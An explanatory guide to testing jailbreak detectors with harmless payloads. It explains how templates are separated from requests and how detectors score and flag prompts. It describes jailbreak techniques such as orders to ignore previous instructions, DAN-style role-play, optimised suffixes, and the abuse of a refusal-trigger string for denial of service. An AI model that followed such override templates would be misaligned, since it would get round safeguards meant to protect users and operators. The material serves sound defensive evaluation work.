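# Testing jailbreak detectors with sanitised attack templates

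## Jailbreak templates, payloads and detectors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a scam. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past that training. Because the training does not stop every jailbreak, many companies also use a detector, or guardrail, a separate system that checks prompts and responses for jailbreak attempts and harmful content so that the company can block them.

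The direct way to find out how often a detector works is to run real attacks through it, but this means collecting, storing and sharing working attacks that contain dangerous requests. Sanitised testing avoids some of this. The tester replaces the dangerous request with something harmless, keeps the wording of the jailbreak, and checks what the detector does.

How much a tester can learn from sanitised templates depends partly on what counts as a jailbreak. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of small downloadable detectors, defines jailbreaks by their wording and purpose, as malicious instructions designed to override a model's safety features. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, judges attacks by their outcome. An attack on a guarded model succeeds only if the detector lets it through and the model's response then meets the attacker's harmful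 goal. A jailbreak with a bread recipe inside it can keep all of its overriding language, but it can never succeed in this second sense because the recipe serves no harmful goal.

### Template and payload

A user might type this into a chatbot: *Pretend you are an old baker in a stage play, and answer your apprentice in character. The apprentice asks: how do I bake a plain white loaf?* The question about the loaf is the payload. Everything before it is the template, which could be reused with a question about sourdough. Real templates tend to be longer and to add claims meant to make the model respond as if its rules did not apply, but many can also be separated from the payload just before the question.

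In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write a malicious prompt as *x = e ∥ p*, where an exploit *e* (their word for the template) is joined to a payload *p*. Much of their material came from JailbreakChat, a website where people in 2023 posted templates with a marked gap for the request and voted on which ones worked. After dropping entries that had no gap or needed several turns of conversation, the team had 76 templates. They reused these with different harmful requests to make 3,000 attack prompts. The split between template and payload therefore reflects how people wrote these jailbreaks, which were designed to take any request.

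Some jailbreaks can't be separated into a template and a payload. Piet and colleagues found 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in a second public collection, JailbreakHub, and set aside 1,036 of them as long role-play stories written to draw out explicit content. In such a story the request is the plot, so a tester can't replace it with a harmless one, such as a request for a bread recipe. After sorting the remainder, largely by hand, they had 866 templates without a payload and 72 with one, together about 35% of the collection. A tester who starts from scraped prompts should expect to keep a similar share.

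Other attacks are optimised by software that tries one string of characters after another until the target model complies. The result may be a suffix that looks like gibberish. If the search used a single request, the suffix may not work with any other, so swapping the payload can break the attack being tested. Wang and colleagues note that some of these suffixes do work across requests, and a tester could treat those as templates. Piet and colleagues concentrated on attacks written by people, reasoning that optimised ones are rarer and take more resources to mount. They also report that one of their two detectors was better than the other at catching optimised suffixes absent from the training data.

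Other jailbreaks are spread over a conversation. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack an Italian language model and collected 1,364 conversations, averaging about three adversarial prompts each. In such attacks, each turn may look innocent and the intent shows only in the sequence. No single sentence is the payload, so there is nothing to replace. The method in the following sections applies to single prompts with a separable request and does not test these other attacks.

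### Kinds of detector

Detectors differ in what they examine and how they judge it. Wang and colleagues sort them by when they act (before the model runs, while it runs or after it has answered) and by whether they rely on fixed rules, a trained classifier or another language model. Fixed rules are the simplest method and consist of a list of keywords or character patterns. They need almost no computing power and anyone can inspect them, but they miss any wording that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

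A trained text classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or as ordinary text. The model card of Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* describes a typical one. It has 86 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and it labels prompts as benign or malicious using only the prompt as input. It accepts up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and Meta advises users to split longer prompts into segments and scan each. During testing, a long template and its payload can therefore land in different segments, so that the classifier never receives them together.

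A language model can also act as a judge. The operator writes a fixed prompt that explains what to look for, appends the suspicious text and reads the verdict from the model's answer. This requires no training, but the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave the same small Llama model four different judging prompts and tested it on instructions hidden in outside data such as emails, a problem related to jailbreaks. It caught 11% of the attacks with one prompt and 93% with another, but with the second prompt it also flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts. The answer format also affects the results. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compares OpenAI Guardrails, in which the judge gives a verdict and a confidence score directly, with a format in which the judge first writes down the intent of the text,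 any safety signals and the likely harm. The longer format scored better with every model in the comparison. To describe a detector of this kind, a tester therefore has to record the model, the instructions and the answer format.

Guard models, which fall between classifiers and judges, are language models trained further to give safety verdicts. Many accept either a prompt or a response. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave four guard models the same texts in each slot, and all four did better when the text was in the response slot. For one of them, WildGuard, the chance that a violating case would score above a compliant one rose from 0.785 to 0.875. An earlier draft of the paper mixed the two slots and understated the performance of three of the guards. The texts were regulatory compliance cases, not jailbreaks, but the choice of slot could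 affect a jailbreak test too.

Probes use something other than text. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a small classifier that works on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the basic form. Take the activations *x₁, …, xₙ* of the *n* tokens at one layer, multiply each by a learned list of weights *w*, average the results, add a constant *b*, and squash the total into a number between 0 and 1:

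score = σ( (*w·x₁* + … + *w·xₙ*)/*n* + *b* )

The monitored model already computes the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. Averaging across tokens is a weakness when the harmful part is a small portion of a long text, because the harmless tokens dilute it. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long inputs from designs that use the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens. A one-line request inside a page-long template may well raise the same problem, though they did not set out to test that. They also found it worthwhile to let the probe decide clear cases and send doubtful ones to a language model. Google has put probes informed by this work into Gemini. Outsiders have no access to a closed model's activations, so they cannot run a probe on it themselves and can test the provider's probe only through the behaviour of the whole service.

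Response filters act after the model has begun to answer. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) places one behind a prompt filter to catch attacks that the first filter misses. Response filters can miss attacks too. In a test restricted to jailbreaks that had already drawn an unsafe response, AutoDefense, which checks only responses, caught 47.3%. A response can also look harmless when read without its prompt. For that reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a filter for Anthropic's models that checks the prompt and response together, processing the response in batches as the model produces it. Attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in it over 226,000 queries, compared with 13 over 695,000 for an older system with separate prompt and response filters. The newer filter's rate is about half the older system's, but this is a rough estimate because it is based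 on only two vulnerabilities.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most of these detectors score an input before deciding whether to flag it. In Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard 2, a greeting scores 0.001, and an order to disregard earlier instructions, followed by a placeholder for an unsafe request, scores 1.000. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores above it. The flag rate of a group of test items is the share that the detector flags. This share is called the detection rate for items that should be flagged and the false positive rate for items that should not. Here are made-up counts for one detector at two thresholds.

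| Test items | Number | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to be flagged | 200 | 180 | 140 |
| Ought not to be flagged | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detection rate is 180/200, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the false positive rate to 1% and the detection rate to 70%. Fomin's own probe shows the same trade-off on real data. It caught 71.2% of jailbreaks with 6.8% false positives at a threshold of 0.5, and 59.5% with 3.7% at 0.9. A judge that outputs only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who wants fewer false positives has to rewrite its instructions.

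Even a 1% false positive rate can make most flags false when attacks are rare. If 100 prompts in 100,000 are attacks, the detector in the table, at its stricter threshold, would catch 70 of them and flag 999 innocent prompts, so about 14 in every 15 flags would be false. Operators therefore aim much lower. Cunningham and colleagues set their filter's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. That figure is a flag rate, not a false positive rate, because ordinary traffic contains some attacks. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks in the WildChat data that they had meant to use as harmless examples.

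A detection rate is of little use without its false positive rate, and both apply only to the test set on which they were measured. Meta reports that the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of English-language attacks in a private benchmark, at a false positive rate of 1%. Fomin found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks from public datasets, at a false positive rate of 0.4%. These results are compatible because the tests used different prompts and operating points, and neither figure is a general detection rate for the product.

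When the payload is harmless, what a detector "ought" to flag under these definitions depends on what it is meant to detect. A detector for jailbreak wording ought to flag the baker's template if it contains such wording, whatever the apprentice asks, but a detector for harmful requests ought to let the bread recipe pass.

### Why testers keep real payloads out

Testing with real payloads would answer some questions that testing with harmless ones cannot, but there are several reasons to keep real payloads out of everyday testing, some stronger than others.

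The most serious concern is that the material could leak. Cunningham and colleagues asked their attackers to find jailbreaks that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four of the jailbreaks against the older system drew answers to all eight, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anyone who obtained the records of such an exercise could have the questions, a working jailbreak and the answers. Testing only a prompt detector carries less of this risk because it generates no answers, whereas testing a response filter requires harmful responses. Piet and colleagues published their attacks, including the payloads, and argued that the techniques were already public. That argument is fair for templates from a 2023 website, but much weaker for an attack discovered last week. Removing the payload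 doesn't make a working template safe either, because someone else can add a new one.

The law restricts some material even when it is used only for testing. In the United Kingdom, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. A bare question would seldom count as such information, but a detailed payload or the response to it might. Few testers will want to rely on a court accepting detector evaluation as a reasonable excuse.

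People also have to read the test items. Piet and colleagues checked 318 likely templates by hand, labelled another 1,320 prompts and reviewed 1,200 more that had drawn toxic responses, over 2,800 in all. They warn that the contents may offend readers. Their count shows how much reading a careful dataset requires, but not how it affects the reviewers. If the payloads are harmless, reviewers still have to read the templates, some of which are unpleasant, but not thousands of requests for help with violence or abuse.

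Finally, the tester has usually agreed to terms of use. The licence for Prompt Guard 2 requires users to comply with applicable law and with Meta's acceptable use policy. If they breach the licence, Meta may end it and they must then delete the model, so a careless test could leave the tester without the detector. With a hosted judge, every test item also goes to the company that runs the model, whose monitoring may not distinguish an evaluation from an attack.

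## What a harmless test item can establish

Before writing any test items, a tester has to decide what the test should find out. It could check whether the detector is running, whether it still recognises a text after someone has encoded or disguised it, or which feature of the text it reacts to, such as the template's wording or the request inside it. It could also measure how many real attacks the detector catches. One or two harmless prompts can be enough to show that a detector is running, but no number of them will show how many real attacks it catches. A test designed for one of these purposes can give badly wrong results when used for another.

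### Checking that the detector is running

Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, counts a response with no guardrail data as not flagged, according to its guide *Testing and Validating Guardrails*. A test made up of harmless requests that ought to pass can therefore appear to succeed even when the detector is switched off. The guide also recommends at least one test that goes through the whole application, because calling the detector directly will not reveal faults in how the application connects to it.

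Automatic retries can hide a detector that is working. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier declines a request to Claude, the developer gets a successful response with the refusal recorded in one of its fields. If the developer has set the service to retry declined requests on another Claude model, the tester may see a normal answer to an item that the classifier flagged. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send further requests in that conversation straight to the second model, so the model under test never receives them. A tester should turn retries off and start a new conversation for each item.

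The check needs two texts, one the detector reliably flags and an ordinary one it should let through. If it used only the first, a faulty setup that blocks everything would pass.

### The EICAR test file

The antivirus industry has used a harmless file for this kind of check since the early 1990s. Members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, created it, and EICAR, a European computer security association, published it. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus companies and product testers, later wrote guidance on using it, *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016). According to this guidance, the creators wanted a file whose contents a helpdesk worker could read out over the telephone. The customer would type the characters into a text editor, save the file and see whether the antivirus program reacted.

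The file consists of 68 capital letters, digits and punctuation marks. It is a working program for DOS, an old operating system, that only displays a line identifying it as the test file. Scanners flag it because their makers chose to recognise it. Previously, some companies had made test files that worked only with their own products.

A scanner that flags the file is installed and active, but AMTSO points out that this does not prove the scanner has the right settings or can even detect a real virus. The scanner may respond differently to the file than to malware, partly because most security researchers think it wrong to label a harmless file as malicious. Failure to flag it is also weak evidence, since no company has to support the file.

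AMTSO says that the EICAR file should not be used to test how well products detect real malware. Modern scanners look for suspicious behaviour and general features of malicious code, whereas detecting the EICAR file requires an exact match with a known sequence of characters. Some people have altered the file and compared how scanners respond. But an altered file is no longer the test file, and if it is still harmless, a scanner that ignores it has made no mistake. AMTSO is more accepting of testers who put the intact file inside something else, such as a compressed archive, which can show whether a scanner looks inside archives.

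Attackers can also use a widely recognised test string to disguise an attack. One worm began with the EICAR characters, and many scanners reported it as the harmless test file. EICAR and the antivirus companies then tightened the definition, so that only blank characters may follow the original 68 characters and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters. A jailbreak detector that let through any prompt containing a familiar test phrase would have the same weakness.

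### Simulated viruses and disguised samples

Doren Rosenthal marketed a virus simulator for many years, and some testers used it to compare products. They assumed that a scanner able to detect a virus should also detect a simulation of it, which AMTSO calls a false premise. Different companies' scanners can recognise the same virus by different features, so there is no reason to expect all of them to react to the fragments that a simulator reproduces.

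*The (testing) world turned upside down* (Harley, 2017) quotes an open letter from 2000 whose signatories argued that simulated viruses invert the results of a test, because a product gains marks for wrongly reporting an infection and loses them for correctly finding none. Some companies made their products detect simulators anyway to avoid doing badly in reviews, which Harley thinks legitimised poor tests. In his view, detecting a simulator shows only that a product can detect that simulator.

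Spycar, a set of harmless programs that behaved like spyware, had a better rationale than the EICAR file. Its creators compared EICAR to the test button on a smoke detector, and Spycar to a safe imitation of a fire. Spycar could have shown whether a product recognised suspicious behaviour, but companies wrote signatures for the Spycar programs themselves, so a product could pass without recognising the behaviour. Published jailbreak templates can lose their value as tests in the same way if developers train detectors on them.

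Antivirus testers have a sounder way to check whether a product can detect disguised material. Malware authors often compress their programs with a tool called a packer, which changes the bytes of the file but not what the program does. AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016) describes a test in which the tester takes a sample that the product already detects, repacks it and scans it again. If the product misses the repacked sample, the packer is the likely reason. According to the paper, critics of this method say that testers could collect packed samples from the internet instead, and that repacking produces combinations that may never occur in practice. Supporters reply that searching for suitable samples is not always practical and that making them is quicker.

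The same design works for prompts. The tester starts with a text that the detector flags in plain form, applies a transform and checks whether the verdict changes. An item that the detector missed in plain form is no use here, because a second miss would give no information about the transform. A flag on the altered text can also be ambiguous, because some detectors can flag text simply because it is encoded. The tester therefore needs to encode ordinary text in the same way and check whether the detector flags that too.

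### Test strings for AI systems

At least one AI company has offered developers something like the EICAR string. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation included a string that developers could send to Claude to trigger a refusal, so that they could test how their application handled one, for example when it arrived halfway through an answer. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, the string gave the same result every time and saved developers from having to write a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules. A refusal triggered this way was no evidence that Claude's classifiers could recognise a harmful request.

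The string also let outsiders disrupt applications. Anyone who could get it into text that Claude processed, such as a support ticket, could make Claude stop responding. If the application kept the string in its conversation history, later requests failed too. Frichette reports that the string no longer worked as of May 2026, and a later version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, does not include such a string.

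Microsoft provides a file of runnable code that simulates a jailbreak attempt, a phishing link and a suspicious program connecting to the system, so that security teams can check whether Microsoft's monitoring raises the right alerts. Swift (2025) calls it "the EICAR test for AI workloads" in *Defender for AI services*. The purpose is similar, but the EICAR file is a single fixed string that many companies support, while these simulations are for one company's product. There may be no jailbreak string with that kind of support. garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, can check responses for the EICAR string and for similar strings made for spam and phishing filters, but its list has no equivalent for jailbreak detectors.

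A tester can still use any harmless text that a detector's documentation gives as an example of something it flags. Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2 includes a four-word order to ignore previous instructions, which the classifier labels malicious. If an installed copy doesn't flag that sentence, something is probably wrong with the installation. Some products also let operators block words of their choice, so a tester can block an invented word and use it as a safe trigger. This tests only the word filter, and the jailbreak classifier could still be off.

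### The correct verdict on a sanitised template

A sanitised template can keep the exact wording attackers used and change only the request, so it is not quite a simulation, unlike Rosenthal's program, which imitated viruses. Whether a detector should flag the template depends on how the detector's developers define its task.

Prompt Guard 2 is a technique detector, meaning that it looks for jailbreak wording. According to its model card, it labels a prompt malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". It should therefore flag a template that contains a command to disregard earlier instructions followed by a request for a bread recipe.

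Llama Guard 4, also from Meta, is a harm detector, meaning it looks for harmful requests or content. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes it as a classifier that labels prompts and responses safe or unsafe and lists the content categories that unsafe ones violate. A request for a bread recipe violates no category, so the correct label is "safe", however much jailbreak wording surrounds it.

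Anthropic's newer classifiers also sort requests mainly by subject, with categories that include cyber harm and biological harm, and Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger them. But one category covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, and some templates may include such a request. A refusal in this category could be correct even if the payload is harmless, so the tester should check the category before counting the refusal as a false alarm.

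Many products combine both kinds of detector. AWS's *Using the API* shows that developers using Amazon's Bedrock service can request a content check for subjects such as violence and hate, and a separate prompt-attack check that covers jailbreaks. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returns an error that identifies the category responsible for a block. Flagging the bread template is correct for the prompt-attack check but a false alarm for the violence check. A tester who records only that the product blocked the prompt cannot tell which check flagged it.

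A language model acting as a judge can be either kind of detector, depending on the operator's instructions. If the operator asks for a single verdict on whether a prompt is "a jailbreak or harmful", a judge that flags the bread template has followed the instructions, but the tester will not know whether it flagged the template as a jailbreak or as harmful. Asking for two separate verdicts is better. If the operator asks only whether the prompt is "dangerous", there may be no clear correct answer, and the tester should not score the judge on sanitised templates until someone has clarified the instructions.

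### Templates that fall between definitions

Even technique detectors do not all define a jailbreak the same way. Microsoft's detector, as Swift describes it, looks for techniques including orders to change the rules, fake conversations embedded in a prompt, role-play as an unrestricted character, and encoding tricks. Meta's definition is narrower because it requires an explicit attempt to override instructions.

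A prompt that asks a model to play an old baker answering an apprentice meets neither definition, so both detectors should let it through. A template that asks the model to play a character with no rules fits Microsoft's description. If the template never mentions earlier instructions, it is less clear whether it fits Meta's, although the model card lists DAN prompts, a well-known family of jailbreaks built around such a character, among the detector's targets. The tester should use each detector's own definition to decide the correct verdict for each template before running the test, and should report doubtful cases separately. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to settle those cases in whichever way makes the results look tidier.

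A prompt can also contain jailbreak wording without using it as an instruction. Someone might paste in a template and ask for a translation or an explanation of why it works. Splunk's *M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts*, a rule for finding jailbreak attempts in records of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, lists academic discussion of AI's limitations and security professionals testing a system as possible sources of false positives. By that standard, a flag on a tester's prompt would be a false positive because the tester means no harm. The standard is reasonable for an investigator deciding whether to pursue an employee, but a detector that receives only the text has no information about who sent it or why. A sanitised item should therefore give the model the template as an instruction, as an attacker would, and the tester should judge the detector's verdict on the text alone.

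An operator may prefer to let through a request for a bread recipe written in jailbreak language, because it does no damage, and can still count the flag as correct. A technique detector detects the wording, and the operator can then decide whether to block the prompt, log it or send it to a harm detector for a second check.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Suppose a tester puts harmless requests into 200 templates that each contain an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions, and runs them through two harm detectors. Detector A flags 10 and detector B flags 160. Since none of the items contains a harmful request, the false positive rate on these items is 5% for A and 80% for B. If the tester counted every item as an attack, these figures would be taken for detection rates, which would make B seem much better. The open letter described this inversion.

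The test cannot measure how many attacks either harm detector misses, because it contains nothing that a harm detector should flag. A's low false positive rate is no evidence that it would catch a harmful request in the same templates, since a detector that flags nothing would have a rate of 0%.

To measure misses without using harmful text, the tester has to give the harm detector something it ought to flag. If the operator can change the detector's policy, the tester can treat a harmless subject, such as bread, as forbidden for the test. A request about bread that gets through inside an attack template then counts as a miss. The result shows how well the detector enforces a ban on bread. The detector may be better or worse at catching requests about weapons, which its developers probably prepared it for much more thoroughly.

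For a technique detector, the same 200 items do measure misses. If it flags 160 of them, it has missed 40, and its detection rate on those templates is 80%. The items cannot measure its false positive rate. For that, the tester needs ordinary prompts and preferably some harmless role-plays, like the baker's, which resemble jailbreaks but don't try to override anything.

The 80% is also not an estimate of the share of real attacks the technique detector would catch. Attackers use templates in different proportions from the tester, write new ones, and sometimes use attacks with no separable payload. The payload may also affect the detector's score, so the detector could flag a template containing a bread recipe but miss the same template with a different payload.

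AMTSO argues more broadly against substitutes, suggesting that anyone skilled enough to use the EICAR file well in a product comparison would probably have the facilities to test with real malware instead. This argument is less persuasive for jailbreaks. A tester can keep a malware sample inside an isolated laboratory, but anyone testing a hosted jailbreak detector has to send the harmful request to the company that runs it. Sanitised items therefore have more uses here than in antivirus testing, but only real attacks, harmful requests included, can show how many real attacks a detector catches.

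| Question | Detector type | Correct verdict | Sufficient material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the detector running? | Either | Flag the known trigger and pass the ordinary prompt | One documented trigger and one ordinary prompt, both sent through the whole application |
| Can it read altered text? | Technique | Flag the altered template | Sanitised templates that it flags in plain form, then transformed, with transformed ordinary text for comparison |
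| Can it read altered text? | Harm | Flag the altered request | Requests about a stand-in topic that it flags in plain form, then transformed, with transformed ordinary text for comparison |
| What does it react to? | Technique | Flag the template with a harmless request and pass the same request alone | Sanitised templates, and the same harmless requests without them |
| What does it react to? | Harm | Pass the template with a harmless request and flag the stand-in request with or without a template | Sanitised templates, and requests about a stand-in topic with and without them |
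| How many real attacks does it catch? | Either | Flag the attack | A live set of real attacks with their harmful requests |

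## Replacing the harmful request in a template

To make a sanitised test set, a tester collects templates, removes near-duplicates, separates each template from its payload, replaces the payload with something harmless and checks the result. Piet and colleagues followed most of these steps to build *JailbreaksOverTime*, but they put harmful requests in the templates to make complete attacks. A tester can follow much of their method and insert harmless content instead.

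### Collecting templates and removing near-duplicates

Each template needs a record of its source and the date it appeared. The date matters because attackers change their wording. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on the first month of their data missed more jailbreaks as the months passed. They took their dates for JailbreakChat from 188 archived copies of the site, and dated each template to the day when its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by the most. This is the date of a template's peak popularity, so some templates were probably in use earlier.

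The team then drew ten templates for each day, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them fastest. Two of the 76 templates were never drawn, so the 3,000 resulting prompts repeat the other 74 about 40 times each on average. The repetition reasonably imitates what users might have typed, but a detector can do well by recognising a few popular templates. For a sanitised set it is simpler to keep one copy of each template and record its popularity separately.

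Ready-made template libraries need dates too. Promptfoo's *Jailbreak Templates Strategy* describes a tool that puts any of 67 fixed templates in front of a test case, which can be harmless. The templates date from 2022 and 2023, and the documentation recommends them only for testing known techniques. Flagging all 67 therefore shows that a detector catches attacks its developers have had years to collect.

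People often copy a template and change a name or a sentence, so a collection of 500 prompts may contain far fewer templates. Piet and colleagues reduced 3,219 JailbreakHub prompts to 2,674 by comparing source and time. This would miss a reworded copy posted elsewhere a week later. To find JailbreakHub prompts derived from JailbreakChat templates, they compared the first 150 characters, which is quick but misses copies with a new opening and can merge different templates that start the same way.

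A more thorough method compares runs of words. Let *A* and *B* be the sets of all three-word runs in two texts:

similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If someone changes "baker" to "miller" in *Pretend you are an old baker in a stage play*, the two versions share 5 of 11 distinct three-word runs, a similarity of 0.45. If someone makes the same change in the middle of a 300-word template, the versions share 295 of 301 runs, a similarity of 0.98. A cutoff that works for long templates can therefore miss copies of short ones, and someone has to read the pairs that score near the cutoff.

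### Separating the template from the payload

Most of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected had no payload. They found some of those in JailbreakHub by searching for phrases common in reusable templates, such as "if you have understood", which often appears near the end of a template. Of the 318 prompts found this way, 223 turned out on reading to be reusable jailbreaks. The team added a short connecting phrase and a placeholder to each template without a payload, to match the JailbreakChat style.

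When a prompt contains a payload, a language model can help locate the text to replace. Piet and colleagues used one this way in their detector, but not to assemble the dataset. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, three worked examples and asked it to return both the prompt with a placeholder in place of the payload and an exact copy of the payload, so that either output could make up for an error in the other. GPT-4o-mini correctly separated 95% of a test set of jailbreaks joined to harmful requests, and the larger GPT-4o separated 98%.

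In the remaining cases, the model either refused the task or missed part of the payload. An incomplete cut mattered little for the paper's detector, because the template often still worked. In a sanitised set, however, it leaves part of a harmful request in text that the tester believes is clean. At a 5% error rate, 1,000 prompts could include up to 50 bad cuts, so a person should check every prompt. The model also had trouble with nonsensical text, and in one ordinary prompt it cut in the middle of the word "Professional".

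A program can do part of the checking by putting the copied payload back into the template and comparing the result with the original prompt. If the two differ, the model changed or lost some wording. Even if they match, the cut may be in the wrong place, because part of the payload may still be in the template.

### Four replacements for the payload

Piet and colleagues then filled the gaps with harmful requests from two public datasets, BeaverTails and JailBreakV-28k, and a list of forbidden questions from JailbreakHub. After removing repeats, they had more than 3,900 distinct requests, enough to give a different one to each of the roughly 3,900 prompts without a payload. They used distinct requests so that a detector could not learn to recognise a few common ones.

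Sanitised testing removes the harmful request from the template, or never inserts one, and puts something else in its place. If every item asks the same question about bread, the results may depend on that question, so the tester should draw replacements from a varied pool.

Suppose a collector had found the baker's template containing an eight-word question about breaking into a shop. The table gives four ways to replace that question. The template has no jailbreak wording, so it only shows where each replacement goes.

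| Replacement | Text after "The apprentice asks:" | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Empty placeholder | *(request)* | Storing the template, and checking whether its wording alone triggers a technique detector |
| Matched harmless request | *how do I bake a plain white loaf?* | Measuring a technique detector's misses and a harm detector's false alarms on complete prompts |
| Inert marker string | *zq-4471-tolva* | Tracing the item through logs, and finding which segment of a long prompt contained the payload |
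| Stand-in topic | *how do I repot an overgrown house fern?* | Measuring a harm detector's misses under a policy that forbids help with houseplants |

A prompt with an empty placeholder contains no request for a harm detector to judge, so a pass is uninformative. A technique detector can still flag the prompt, as Prompt Guard 2 does. But JailbreakChat published its templates with a standard bracketed placeholder, and a classifier trained on copies of the site may have learned to treat the placeholder itself as a sign of a jailbreak. The placeholder version is most useful as a master copy that testers fill in before testing.

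The loaf question resembles the original in length and grammar, since both have eight words and begin with "how do I". Length matters because some classifiers split long prompts into segments and some probes average over every token. The tester should also avoid words with a second, violent meaning, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a frozen computer program. Piet and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged some harmless text, including some with words like "wound" and "abuse".

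A harmless request, such as how to bake bread, does not need a jailbreak, however closely the tester matches it to the original. A language model judge that considers the user's intent may therefore decide that the prompt is not an attack, even if it would have flagged the same template with the original question. The tester would then underestimate how often the judge catches that template in real use.

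An inert marker is a meaningless string chosen to appear nowhere else. It is easy to find in logs, but it isn't a request, and it can look like the gibberish that attackers generate by automated search. A detector trained to catch that gibberish might flag the marker regardless of the template. The tester should make new markers for each run, since a detector trained on an old test set could learn to recognise its markers.

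### Making a harmless subject forbidden

A stand-in topic works only if the system under test treats it as forbidden. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made language models refuse maths questions, either through an instruction in the system prompt or by training them on examples of refusals. They wanted to test whether the answers that jailbreaks obtain are correct, which is hard to judge for a bomb design but easy for school maths. They also made models refuse biology questions, but those came from a test of weapons-related knowledge, so the maths version suits sanitised testing better.

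The models didn't refuse every question even before an attack. With the system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 refused 99.6% of the maths problems, but the 8-billion version refused only 69.5%. Training raised the smaller model's rate to 95.1%. Suppose a tester skipped this baseline and found that the smaller model, under the system prompt, answered 35% of the questions inside a template. The tester might attribute all of those answers to the template, although the model already answered about 30% of the questions without one. A tester should first send each stand-in request on its own and keep only those that the system refuses or flags.

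This design can also help test whether a template still works after sanitising. The loaf question can't show this on an ordinary chatbot, which would answer it with or without a template. If a model whose system prompt bans fern questions refuses them when asked directly but answers them inside the template, the template has overcome the ban. It may not overcome the model's safety training, however. A template that orders the model to ignore earlier instructions directly targets a ban in the system prompt, and such a ban may be easier to defeat.

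### Detectors that accept a written policy

Some detectors can enforce a ban on houseplant advice without retraining. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 as two downloadable models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The operator puts a written policy in the system message and the text to be judged in the user message. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for several situations, including when developers lack enough examples to train a good classifier, as they almost certainly would for a ban on houseplant advice.

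OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises writing the policy in four parts. A short version for the stand-in topic might be:

- **Instructions:** Answer 1 if the text breaks the policy and 0 if it does not.
- **Definitions:** A houseplant is a plant that someone grows indoors in a pot.
- **Criteria:** A request for help with watering, feeding or repotting a houseplant breaks the policy. A request about outdoor plants, or a story that mentions a fern, does not.
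- **Examples:** "How often should I water a fern?" is 1. "How do I prune an apple tree?" is 0.

The guide suggests four to six examples close to the boundary and a total of 400 to 600 tokens, so a real policy would be longer. It also warns that adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy, so the tester should give the detector only the houseplant policy unless the test is meant to cover several policies.

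In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the 120b model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly when given several policies at once. A text counted as correct only if the model's label was right for every policy. Applying a single ban on houseplant advice should be much easier. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

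A template can also interfere with the detector judging it. OpenAI tested whether a user message could make the models say a phrase that the system message told them to withhold. The larger model withheld it in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%. These were chat tests, and results may differ for classification, but they suggest that a template might sometimes cause the detector to disregard its policy. The tester should count that as a miss. The detector's written reasoning may help identify the cause, though OpenAI warns that it can include policy language that nobody supplied.

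Other detectors accept policies in different ways. *DynaGuard* (2025) includes a prompt for Llama Guard that adds a custom policy as a fifteenth category, after a list of fourteen harms. A tester could use this prompt to try a stand-in topic on a detector built around a fixed list, but the other fourteen categories still apply, so the tester should check which category the detector reports. *LPG* (2026) reports that detectors that write out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower in its tests, and proposes one that reasons over a policy without writing out each step. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained detectors to judge AI agents' actions under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Their mid-sized model was right 89.3% of the time on their own test and 71.8% on another policy benchmark, so a tester should measure accuracy on the stand-in policy itself.

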